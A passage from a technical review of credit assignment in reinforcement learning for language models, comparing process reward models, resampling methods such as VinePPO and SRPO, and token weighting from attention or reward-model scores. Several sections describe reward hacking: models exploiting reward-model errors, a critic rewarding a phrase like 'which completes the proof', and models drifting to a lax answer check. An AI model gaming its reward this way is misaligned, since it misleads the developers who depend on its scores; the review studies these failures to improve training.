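where $K$ is the number of steps and $y_i$ is 1 if the label for step $i$ is "correct" and 0 otherwise. Confident mistakes make this loss large. Some newer PRMs write a critique of the step before scoring it. As Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, the score is then often the probability that the PRM gives to "yes" rather than "no" when it delivers its verdict.

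Comparing whole solutions requires a way to combine the step scores. Suppose four steps score 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The mean is 0.76, which nearly hides the bad step. The minimum is 0.3 and the product is 0.23. The product also penalises long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.97 each multiply to only 0.54. The process reward model in *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that each step is sound given that all earlier ones were, so the product of its scores is the estimated probability that the whole solution is right.

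Developers use these scores in three ways. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N complete solutions and the PRM picks one. In beam search, the PRM scores partial solutions and the model continues only the best of them. In reinforcement learning, the scores become rewards.

A PRM that works well for selecting solutions may not work well as a training reward. During selection, the candidates come from a fixed model that has not adapted to the PRM, and the PRM is useful if it ranks sound solutions above most others. During training, the model changes in response to the PRM's scores, so any feature the PRM overrates becomes more common and the outputs drift away from those the PRM was trained on. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the model may also learn to exploit the PRM's errors.

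### Faulty reasoning behind correct answers

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained the model by expert iteration, in which the model writes many candidates, a rule picks the best, and the model learns to imitate them. One rule picked solutions with correct answers. Another picked the solution scored highest by an outcome reward model, which is trained to predict whether the final answer is right. A third picked candidates one step at a time by their PRM scores.

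Without a reward model, the model trained on final answers answered 23.5% of problems incorrectly, and the model trained to imitate human solutions answered 22.3% incorrectly. But when the researchers checked the solutions with correct answers, they found reasoning errors in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. The table gives the results when a reward model also picked the final solution from 96 samples.

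| Starting model | Reward during training | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among correct answers (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with five examples | Correct final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Prompted with five examples | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Correct final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
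| Fine-tuned on human solutions | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The paper's abstract reports that reasoning errors fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from earlier work with a different model, PaLM-540B. The 3.4% comes from training with an outcome reward model, and the process reward model (PRM) did slightly worse, so the drop doesn't measure the benefit of judging each step.

Uesato and colleagues compare a reasoning error rate of 12.4% for the best model trained directly on final answers from a prompted start with 3.8% for the PRM. These two models differed in their starting point as well as their reward. Among models that had first learned from human solutions, rewarding correct answers led to 3.7% reasoning errors and rewarding steps led to 3.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating human reasoning and using a reward model to pick the solution, while the step-by-step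 training reward added nothing measurable. Each error rate also has a wide range, where the lower end counts only errors that both raters found and the upper end counts errors that either found. Each model's estimate is based on 200 problems.

The drop from 12.4% to 5.5% in the first two rows is more surprising, because the outcome reward model learned only from final answers and gave each complete solution one score. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising valid steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. A whole-output reward can improve reasoning if the score reflects its quality. They warn that this result may be specific to maths, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers. In other domains a bad process can improve the measured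 outcome, as when manipulation raises reported satisfaction.

### PRM800K and the case from selection

In 2023, Hunter Lightman, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They collected 800,000 human step labels, released as PRM800K, and trained one reward model on steps and another on outcomes. A language model wrote many solutions to each test problem, and each reward model scored them. The PRM gave its highest score to a correct solution more often than the outcome model did, and its lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. Its top-scoring solutions were correct for 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. Labelling selected solutions instead of random ones made the labels considerably more useful.

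OpenAI concluded that process supervision has a negative "alignment tax" in maths, meaning that the safer method is also the more capable one, but said the effect in other domains was unknown. Its announcement describes the work as rewarding each correct step, but the experiment used the process reward model (PRM) to select finished solutions and counted how many had the right final answer. This is good evidence that step labels produce a better selector, but it does not show whether a model trained on the scores would make fewer reasoning errors. On GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues had found no such advantage.

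### Separate rewards for separate errors

Maths steps are right or wrong, but ordinary prose can fail in several ways at once. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained one reward model for each kind of error and let each score text at its own resolution. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

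$R_k$ scores segment $j$ of output $y$ to prompt $x$ for error type $k$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ applies that score at $T_j^k$, the segment's last token, and $w_k$ is the error type's weight. The last term discourages the model from moving far from its initial version.

"Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training" applied this approach to long factual answers, using three reward models. One scored parts of sentences for relevance, repetition and coherence, another scored each sentence for factual accuracy, and a third scored the completeness of the whole answer. In one example, an answer wrongly states that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, then correctly adds that it boils at a lower temperature there. A single preference score of −0.35 penalises both sentences, whereas the factual rewards are −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second.

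This training did better than ordinary preference training on every type of error, in both human and automatic evaluation. Annotators agreed more about specific errors than about which of two answers was better, and marking errors took about six minutes per question, no longer than comparing answers. But the new rewards measured different things as well as scoring smaller pieces of text, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from scoring smaller pieces.

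Their experiment on toxic language separates the two much better. A toxicity classifier, Perspective, gave a score $P$ between 0 and 1. The whole-output reward was $1 - P(y)$. The finer reward paid each sentence for the change it made:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - P(y_1,\dots,y_j).$$

These changes sum over all sentences to the toxicity at the start minus $P(y)$. This sum differs from the whole-output reward only by a constant for each prompt, so the two versions had the same objective, apart from any discounting of later rewards. A version of GPT-2 began with a toxicity of 0.192, measured as the worst of four samples. Training reduced it to 0.130 with the whole-output reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text.

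This is better evidence for finer credit itself than any of the PRM comparisons above. However, the outputs were at most 48 tokens long, and the Perspective classifier both supplied the reward and measured the result, so part of the drop in toxicity could reflect toxic language that it misses. Toxicity fell faster with sentence rewards, as expected if they reduce credit noise. Because the objective was the same, longer training might have narrowed the gap.

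### Promise and validity

Human labels are expensive because every solution needs several of them. Zheng and colleagues' survey reports averages of 7.1 and 13.4 steps per solution in two common PRM benchmarks. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper labels, but these often measure something other than whether a step is valid.

Suppose a model is asked for the price of 12 pens at £3 each, with £6 off the total, and succeeds 80% of the time. In one attempt, it makes an arithmetic mistake, notices it and finishes correctly. The success rates here are invented for illustration.

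| Step | Valid? | First-mistake rule | Success rate from here | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 38 | No | Incorrect | 60% | −20 points |
| Checking: 12 × 3 is 36 | Yes | Incorrect | 95% | +35 points |
| 36 − 6 = 30 | Yes | Incorrect | 100% | +5 points |

The success rate measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a given point. A false step can have a high success rate if the model usually catches the error, and a valid step can have a low one if it starts an approach that the model cannot finish or follows an earlier mistake. The first-mistake rule also handles self-correction badly, because it marks the correction as incorrect.

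*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels each step by its potential to lead to the right answer. A second model, the completer, continues the solution N times from each step. A "hard" label marks the step as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and a "soft" label records the fraction that do. In the example, a hard label would almost certainly mark the false sum as good.

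With four continuations per step, hard labels agreed with human judgement on 86% of 160 steps from GSM8K. More continuations made them less accurate, because a single success is enough for a hard label to mark a step as good. If the completer recovers from a bad step 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and over 99% with 64. A soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, so for the same step it would approach 10%. Soft labels did move closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew, but PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

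Given 256 solutions per MATH problem from a LLaMA2-70B model, the resulting PRM picked a correct one 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. Its advantage was smaller on GSM8K, and *Math-Shepherd* suggests that a PRM helps less on easier problems with fewer steps. This would also help explain why OpenAI found a larger benefit than Uesato and colleagues did.

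*Math-Shepherd* separately tested the PRM in training. Rewarding each step with the PRM's scores beat using an outcome reward model by 0.8 to 2.4 points across two 7B models and two tests. Mistral-7B, for example, rose from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH with step rewards and to 31.3% with outcome rewards. These scores measure only final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning became more valid. The PRM also became less useful as the model changed. Before training, picking Mistral's MATH solutions with the PRM was 2.2 points more accurate than a majority vote, but afterwards it was 1.2 points less accurate.

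### Rewarding progress

Success rates have another drawback as rewards. An output collects one at every step, so steps that make no progress still raise its total. The three steps about pens would earn 0.60 + 0.95 + 1.00 = 2.55. Restating the question first would leave the success rate at 80% but add 0.80 to the total. Rewarding the changes in the last column avoids this. A restatement earns zero, and making the mistake and then correcting it earns 15 points in total, the same as a correct first step that led straight to 95%.

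In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use such changes as step rewards. They argue against rewarding steps for being valid, since a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. They therefore disagree with OpenAI's case for PRMs, although both reward steps.

If the success rates come from the model in training, the changes are the step advantages that an ordinary outcome reward already gives on average. Adding them to the reward then makes the average update larger without changing its direction. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different model, the prover, and give each step the effective reward

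$$Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h).$$

The first term is the success rate of the model in training, $\pi$, after it takes step $a_h$ from prefix $s_h$. The second is the change that step makes in the success rate of the prover, $\mu$, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. Summed over a complete solution, the prover's changes would equal the final result minus a constant, but the formula credits each step only with its own change, so the second term changes the objective. The model learns to favour steps that would help the prover, even when they don't yet help the model itself.

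The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the model succeeds 5% of the time after one possible step and 20% after another. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps the best succeeds 19% of the time after the first step and 59% after the second, which widens the difference from 15 points to 40. With 64 attempts, it succeeds 96% and nearly 100% of the time, and the difference shrinks to about 4 points.

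Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning. With progress rewards, Setlur and colleagues report a gain of more than 6% in accuracy and five to six times the sample efficiency on Gemma 2 models. They aimed to find more correct answers, and their method has no term for whether a step is true. It would discourage padding that lowers the prover's chance of reaching a correct answer, but not a false step from which the prover easily recovers.

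### Other judges

A language model can also judge directly whether a step is valid. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) notes that prompted language models have beaten trained process reward models (PRMs) on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. How well this works depends on the model used as the judge. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists average scores on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. Small prompted models scored between 5.1 and 32.6, while existing open PRMs of similar size scored between 26.6 and 31.5. The score combines accuracy at locating errors with accuracy at recognising error-free solutions.

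When a step has a formal meaning, a program can check it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each step against the declared types of the operations it uses, which requires no step labels and avoids the errors of a learned judge. Such checks cover only what someone has formally specified.

Jia and colleagues themselves need only final answers. They assume that a solution is wrong if any step is wrong and right if every step is right. Their PRM predicts the probability $e_t$ that the reasoning contains an error by step $t$, then combines the predictions into one for the whole solution:

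$$\hat{e} = \sum_{t} w_t e_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(e_t/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/\alpha)}.$$

Training compares $\hat{e}$ with whether the final answer was wrong. The weights favour the steps that look most faulty, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly. Using only the highest prediction failed because the PRM learned to judge only the last step and gave the others a trivial value.

With a 7B model, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and 38.1 for PQM, a PRM trained to rank steps. However, Jia and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using one of the benchmark's four parts, and PQM did better on the two hardest parts. They acknowledge that their method still trails PRMs trained on human step labels. The method also assumes that every step leading to a correct answer is sound, which is false when faulty reasoning reaches a correct answer,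 the problem that motivates process supervision. The face-mask solution, for example, would train the PRM to score every one of its steps as sound.

A model that is better at finding errors is not necessarily better at selecting solutions either. PQM scored about 10 points higher on ProcessBench than the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, but it chose a correct solution from the candidates less often (52.0% versus 53.8%).

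### PRMs in 2026

Zheng and colleagues' survey describes process reward models for code, images, web navigation, robotics and medicine, with labels from people, automatic methods or both. It rates them better than outcome reward models at locating errors and guiding search, but more expensive, harder to transfer between domains and easier to exploit. Tree search has become a common way to label steps. One version repeatedly narrows down the part of a solution that contains the first error, which takes fewer continuations than testing every step. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes tree search as the most effective automatic method.

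PRMs often fail to pick a correct solution even when one is available. Zhang and colleagues had reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct choose among 128 candidate solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. At least one candidate was correct for 90.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model picked a correct solution for 49.2%, an ordinary PRM for 54.6% and their own PRM for 56.6%. In beam search with a larger maths model, the ordinary PRM did no better than the outcome reward model (60.1% against 60.7%), while theirs reached 64.1%. The benefit of step scores therefore depends on how developers train the PRM and what they use it for.

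Most of this evidence comes from maths and other formal reasoning, where people can usually agree on whether a step is correct. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that a system answering from retrieved documents needs a judge that checks both the logic of each step and its support in the documents. *BioPRM* (2026) builds a separate set of labels for laboratory protocols. For agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and that PRMs must estimate this from eventual outcomes. Their labels then reflect how likely an action is to lead to a good outcome, so an agent could still earn a high score for an unsound action that usually ends well.

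## The case for measuring each step's effect by resampling

A judge of individual steps can be wrong, and a model in training can learn to exploit its mistakes. Supporters of resampling therefore use only the reward they trust, usually a check of the final answer, to work out what each step contributed. They have the model finish an output several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, and conclude that the step helped if the second set succeeds more often.

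Setlur and colleagues also reward changes in success rates, but they measure them with a separate prover, which changes the objective. The methods below are meant to use the success rates of the model being trained. The resulting credit is an estimate of what the outcome reward already gives each step on average, so the aim is to remove noise from the credit without rewarding anything new.

### Success before and after a step

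When rewards are simply right or wrong, the value $V(s)$ of a prefix is the probability that the model will succeed from there. If step $j$ takes the model from prefix $s_j$ to prefix $s_{j+1}$, its advantage is

$$A_j = V(s_{j+1}) - V(s_j).$$

Nobody knows the true values, so resampling estimates each one by averaging the rewards of $K$ continuations:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

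Suppose the estimated success rates at four successive points are 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, and the final answer is correct.

| Step | Before | After | Step credit | Whole-output credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Finds the key substitution | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Simplifies the result | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.6 |

The whole-output credit is 0.6, the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.4. The step credits must add up to the same total, so the remaining 0.1 goes to whatever follows the third step.

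*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) shows a model's solution to a problem about complex numbers in which expanding a product raised the estimated success rate from 0.4 to 1.0 and the other four steps had no effect. In a larger sample of competition problems, most steps changed the success rate little or not at all.

The estimates are noisy, however. With nine continuations, the standard error on a success rate of 0.4 is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 9}$, or about 0.16. A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates, so a step that does nothing would typically get a credit of about 0.23, positive or negative. The contribution of 0.5 stands out from this noise, but distinguishing a contribution of 0.05 from zero at two standard errors would take about 770 continuations at each point. Small contributions still push training in the right direction over many outputs,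 because the errors average to zero.

Whole-output credit for the same useless step would vary by about 0.49, so using nine continuations roughly halves the noise. With a single continuation, the noise would rise to 0.69. The errors partly cancel within an output, because an overestimate at one point raises the credit of the step before it and lowers the credit of the step after it.

Noisy success rates cause more trouble when they are used as training labels. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that repeating the sampling could give a different success rate, so a process reward model trained to match one observed rate may learn the noise.

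### Why PPO's critic fell short

PPO's critic was supposed to supply this kind of credit without resampling. Developers train it to predict the final reward from each prefix, and the change from one prediction to the next measures how much a token helped. But every prefix of a successful output has the same training target, whether the model had already solved the problem at that point or had just made a mistake it later corrected.

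Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how accurately a critic predicts the value of each step, using a 7-billion-parameter maths model. They compared its predictions with nearly exact values, which they got by running 256 continuations from each step. The critic looked well trained by a standard measure of fit, but the share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and reached only about 65%. Averages of nine continuations were this accurate 70–90% of the time.

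The critic did even worse at comparing steps. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training. It also became less accurate further into a solution, while resampling became more accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic relies on memorisation early on, where solutions resemble its training data, and fails to generalise to the more varied later steps. These results help explain why GRPO performs well without a critic.

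### VinePPO

VinePPO replaces the critic with resampling and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged:

1. The model writes several outputs for each problem, and a program splits them into reasoning steps.
2. At each boundary between steps, the model receives the text so far and writes nine continuations. Their average reward is the estimated value.
3. Every token in a step gets the change in value across that step as its advantage.
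4. PPO updates the model on the original outputs and discards the continuations.

These advantages give an unbiased gradient for any number of continuations, before accounting for clipping and repeated updates. The table compares accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark.

| Model and test | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
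| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

VinePPO beat GRPO by 5 to 10 points and PPO by 1 to 5. The comparison with PPO is the better test of credit assignment, because the two methods differ only in how they estimate values. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH also rose with more continuations per point, from 19.9% with one to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine.

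Each round of VinePPO training took up to twice as long as a round of PPO for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed fewer rounds, and it matched PPO's best MATH accuracy in two-thirds of the time on the larger model and one-third of the time on the smaller one.

### What resampling costs

All methods in that accuracy comparison trained on the same number of outputs, but VinePPO also generated continuations that it then discarded. If the cuts are evenly spaced, the average continuation is half as long as a full output. Cutting an output in five places and sampling four continuations from each therefore produces as much extra text as ten full outputs, or 91% of all the text the model writes.

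Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested this setting and measured the same 91%. They fixed their hypotheses and main comparisons in advance and gave each method the same budget. With the same number of updates, adding resampled step credit to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH by 1.5 points. With the same number of generated tokens, however, the resampling runs completed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for plain GRPO, and fell behind by the margin shown in the next table.

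| Continuations per cut | Difference from GRPO, equal tokens | Difference from GRPO, equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because computers can generate many continuations at once, and the model doesn't train on them.

These runs were short, and most of them added the step credit to GRPO's whole-output advantage, which leaves the original credit noise in place. In a longer experiment, Singh and colleagues also tried using only the changes in value, which is closer to VinePPO, but this variant finished 1.1 points behind GRPO at equal training time. Choosing better problems was a more productive use of compute. Training on problems that the model was predicted to solve about half the time gained 0.8 and 1.7 points at equal tokens on two of six models,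 with no significant gain on the others.

This doesn't refute VinePPO's results. Singh and colleagues' equal-budget comparisons used models of at most 4 billion parameters, outputs of at most 768 tokens and cuts at fixed positions instead of between reasoning steps. VinePPO's reported time savings were relative to PPO, which has to train a critic. But the experiment shows that a better update isn't necessarily worth the extra compute, and that comparisons at equal numbers of updates overstate the benefit of resampling. Compute also matters when resampling only produces labels. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports about 23,040 GPU hours for labelling nearly a million steps with eight continuations each, or roughly 80 GPU-seconds per step.

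### Resampling from selected points

Most steps barely change the chance of success, so resampling at every step wastes most of the effort. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) resample from a single point in a failed output. For each problem, the model writes four ordinary outputs and four new endings from that point. They score the new endings against each other and exclude the text before that point from the resulting update.

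In Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO), the model returns to a random point. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model reads its failed attempt, names the first faulty step and restarts just before it. According to a theoretical analysis, if only one point in ten offers a clearly better next step, a method that found those points perfectly would need about a hundredth as many samples as random restarts and improve the model about ten times as much per round, ignoring constant factors.

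Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO scored best on seven benchmarks with Qwen and on six with OLMo, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO overall. Some of the Qwen results are below.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad maths | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
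| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |

Oddly, no method improved on the untrained model at olympiad maths, the only subject used in training, and the large gains were in other subjects. Samanta and colleagues interpret these gains as generalisation, but they could also reflect something simpler, such as more reliable answer formatting. The results also varied widely across the three runs of each method. The coding experiment is more convincing because SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO and RRPO, although training and testing used the same problems with different test cases.

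SRPO depends on finding the faulty step. Claude Opus 4.5 checked the restart points chosen in the coding runs and found that about half came too late, so they kept the faulty step. At least one of the four new endings succeeded after 28.7% of the restarts that removed the faulty step, compared with 16.3% of those that kept it.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to compare successful and failed attempts at an agent task and pick a short segment that may have made the difference. The agent then makes eight fresh attempts from before the segment and eight from after it. If the attempts from after the segment succeed more often, the method adds the increase in success rate to the segment's GRPO advantage.

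PROVER, the method Jung and colleagues propose, averaged 59.4% across three tasks with a 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 54.1% for GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 64.4%, compared with 60.1%. Giving GRPO the same number of extra attempts didn't help it, and choosing segments at random removed PROVER's advantage on average. PROVER added only 2% to 17% to the text the agent generated. However, Jung and colleagues report variation between evaluation runs, not between training runs.

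PROVER ignores negative estimates, so its errors no longer average to zero. Suppose the agent succeeds a quarter of the time with or without a selected segment. With eight attempts under each condition, chance alone would give the segment an average bonus of about 0.09. If the language model tends to pick a particular kind of useless action, training could reinforce it.

### Leaving the shared beginning alone

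Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, also restart from a suspected fault, but the model first writes a diagnosis to guide the second attempt. Both attempts share the text before the restart, so comparing them does not show whether that text was good. R3L therefore trains only on the text after the restart. This avoids penalising sound early steps for a later mistake, but it also fails to reinforce a particularly good beginning.

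R3L beat GRPO on nearly every test. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, R3L scored 0.928 against GRPO's 0.720 on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 0.721 against 0.474 on GSM8K. The gains were smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model, where R3L scored 0.948 against 0.933 on ALFWorld and 0.897 against 0.846 on GSM8K.

Little of this improvement comes from credit assignment. When Shi and colleagues let updates reach the shared text again, the smaller model's scores fell only to 0.914 on ALFWorld and 0.706 on GSM8K, drops of about 7% and 6% of R3L's lead over GRPO. Removing the guided second attempts, or the extra weight R3L puts on successful outputs, lowered the scores more. Because the second attempts are guided, the new endings don't come from the model as it normally behaves, so the unbiasedness argument doesn't apply to them.

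### Predicting value from other attempts

GRPO already collects several attempts at each problem, and a critic could learn from them. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (November 2026) trains a language model as a critic to predict the value at each token, given up to 32 other attempts at the same problem, each marked right or wrong. These attempts show what a correct answer looks like and how the model that wrote them usually behaves. The critic must not see the ending of the attempt it is judging, or it would predict the known result at every token, leaving no differences between tokens to learn from.

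Reading other attempts more than halved the critic's squared error, which fell from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of an output, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle and from 0.05 to 0.02 at the end. The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 outputs:

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH 500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.96% | 79.60% | 84.95% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, value changes only | 11.46% | 71.50% | 80.38% |
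| PPO, in-context critic, value changes only | 29.27% | 84.65% | 86.85% |
| PPO, in-context critic, mostly final reward | 16.56% | 79.75% | 83.53% |

The in-context critic helped only when the advantages came entirely from changes in its predictions. With an ordinary critic, the same setting ruined training. The in-context critic's gain over GRPO on a hard maths test is the largest in this group of methods, and it supports the view that accurate credit for each token makes learning more efficient. But the critic had first learned from a large stored collection with 32 attempts per problem, which GRPO didn't use. The experiment also covers only one small model, maths problems and a single round of training with a fixed critic, so it doesn't show whether the critic's predictions stay accurate as the model changes.

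A learned critic can also credit a step that signals success but doesn't cause it. If the critic's estimate of a proof's success is uncertain, the phrase "which completes the proof" raises the predicted value because it is evidence that the proof went well. Training on value changes would then reward the phrase, although it did nothing to make the proof succeed. Resampling avoids this error because it measures what happens when the model continues with and without the phrase.

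Other work seeks estimates that need even less computation. *Hista and Numca* (2026) averages the rewards of all attempts that reach the same intermediate numbers and reports consistently better results than GRPO. However, this method would give the same value to a valid calculation and a lucky guess that produce the same number. *TPPO* (2026) changes how PPO's critic represents value and needs no extra sampling.

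### Flaws that don't change the result

Resampling gives no credit, on average, to a phrase that has no effect. The success rate is the same before and after the phrase, so its estimated credit differs from zero only through estimation error. This requires step credit to replace the whole-output advantage, as in VinePPO. If trainers instead add step credit to that advantage, as in PROVER, the phrase is still reinforced or discouraged according to how well the output containing it happened to score. The same is true in RRPO and SRPO of any phrase after the restart, since all tokens in a new ending share one advantage.

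A flaw that doesn't change the final reward gets zero credit for the same reason. *BRIAR* (2026) notes that reasoning models often keep verifying an answer after they have settled on it. If the answer is right and the checks never change it, the success rate stays at 100%, so even perfect credit assignment does not discourage the extra checks. *BRIAR* adds a separate pressure towards brevity after the model has settled on an answer.

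Faulty reasoning can receive more credit than sound reasoning. Suppose the model in the face-mask problem had a 50% chance of reaching the right answer before it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". The false statement then raises that chance to nearly 100% and receives a credit of about +0.5, so exact credit would reinforce it more reliably than whole-output credit does.

*SCAN* (2025) treats this gap between a step's success rate and its correctness as noise in the labels for process reward models. The gap isn't noise in credit assignment, because the success rate is what an outcome reward trains the model to increase.

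Singh and colleagues found a small spurious behaviour of this kind. Their usual check accepted the last number in a solution if the model hadn't boxed its answer, and over time the models stopped using the box. A stricter check that accepted only boxed answers ended the drift without lowering accuracy.

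## The case for weighting tokens by signals inside the model

Resampling and step labels require a lot of compute or annotation. Supporters of weighting tokens by signals inside the model argue that it requires less, because the models involved have already computed a lot about each token before training assigns any credit. The model that generated the output has computed probabilities for each token and its alternatives, as well as internal activations. A reward model, if there is one, has processed the whole text to score it. These quantities may show which tokens mattered, and most of them require no extra sampling.

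Some developers use signals inside the model to split a reward model's score among the tokens, while others use them to multiply GRPO's single advantage by a different weight for each token.

### Splitting a reward model's score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then gives each new answer one score. PPO normally adds this score at the last token. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose Attention Based Credit, which spreads it out. The reward model is a transformer, a network that combines information from different tokens using attention weights. The method takes the weight that the last layer puts on each token when computing the score, and rescales these weights to sum to one over the output. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token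 $t$ and $R$ is the score, the token's reward is

$$r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t R + (1-\beta)\,R\,\mathbb{1}(t = T).$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how much of the score is spread out, and the rewards add up to $R$ for any $\beta$. The table shows the average reward during training, so faster learning also raises these numbers.

| Task | Score at the last token | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
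| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, spreading the score evenly achieved 86% of the improvement without any information about which tokens mattered. It also kept training stable on longer film reviews, where ordinary training often broke down. Part of the benefit therefore comes from having some reward at every token, which is easier for PPO's critic to predict. The main film review result is better evidence for weighting by attention, because spreading the score evenly did worse than ordinary training in that experiment.

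Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad parts of an answer then get the same treatment.

*RED*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2024), allows both signs. The reward model scores the text after every token, and each token's reward is the change in score:

$$r_t = R(s_{t+1}) - R(s_t).$$

In the paper's example, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The answer begins with "Yes", which gets the largest reward. The reward model already computes the values needed for these intermediate scores when it processes the full text, so they require almost no extra computation.

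On a question-answering task, a LLaMA model's average reward was 1.46 with ordinary PPO, 3.48 with RED and −0.43 with Attention Based Credit. The three methods ranked in the same order with LLaMA 3. GPT-4 also compared the answers with the same model's answers before reinforcement learning. RED raised LLaMA's win rate from 33.5% to 59.5%. For LLaMA 3, it raised both the win rate, from 38% to 44.5%, and the loss rate, from 25.5% to 31.5%. On summaries, RED raised LLaMA 3's reward slightly, but the GPT-4 win rate stayed almost the same. A higher reward-model score is therefore weak evidence of a better answer.

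Li and colleagues also added random amounts to the token rewards and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total fixed. RED still beat ordinary PPO, and they conclude that the reward doesn't have to be split optimally among the tokens. But these random errors would average out. If attention consistently favours the wrong words, that would explain why Attention Based Credit did worse than ordinary PPO in their experiments.

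Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* that single tokens are too small to judge, since many are only fragments of words. They start a new segment wherever the model was very uncertain about the next token, and train a new reward model to score each segment. They need no segment labels, because they train the reward model so that the average of an answer's segment scores predicts which of two answers people preferred. During PPO training, they spread each segment's score evenly over its tokens. The method performed competitively on three chat benchmarks.

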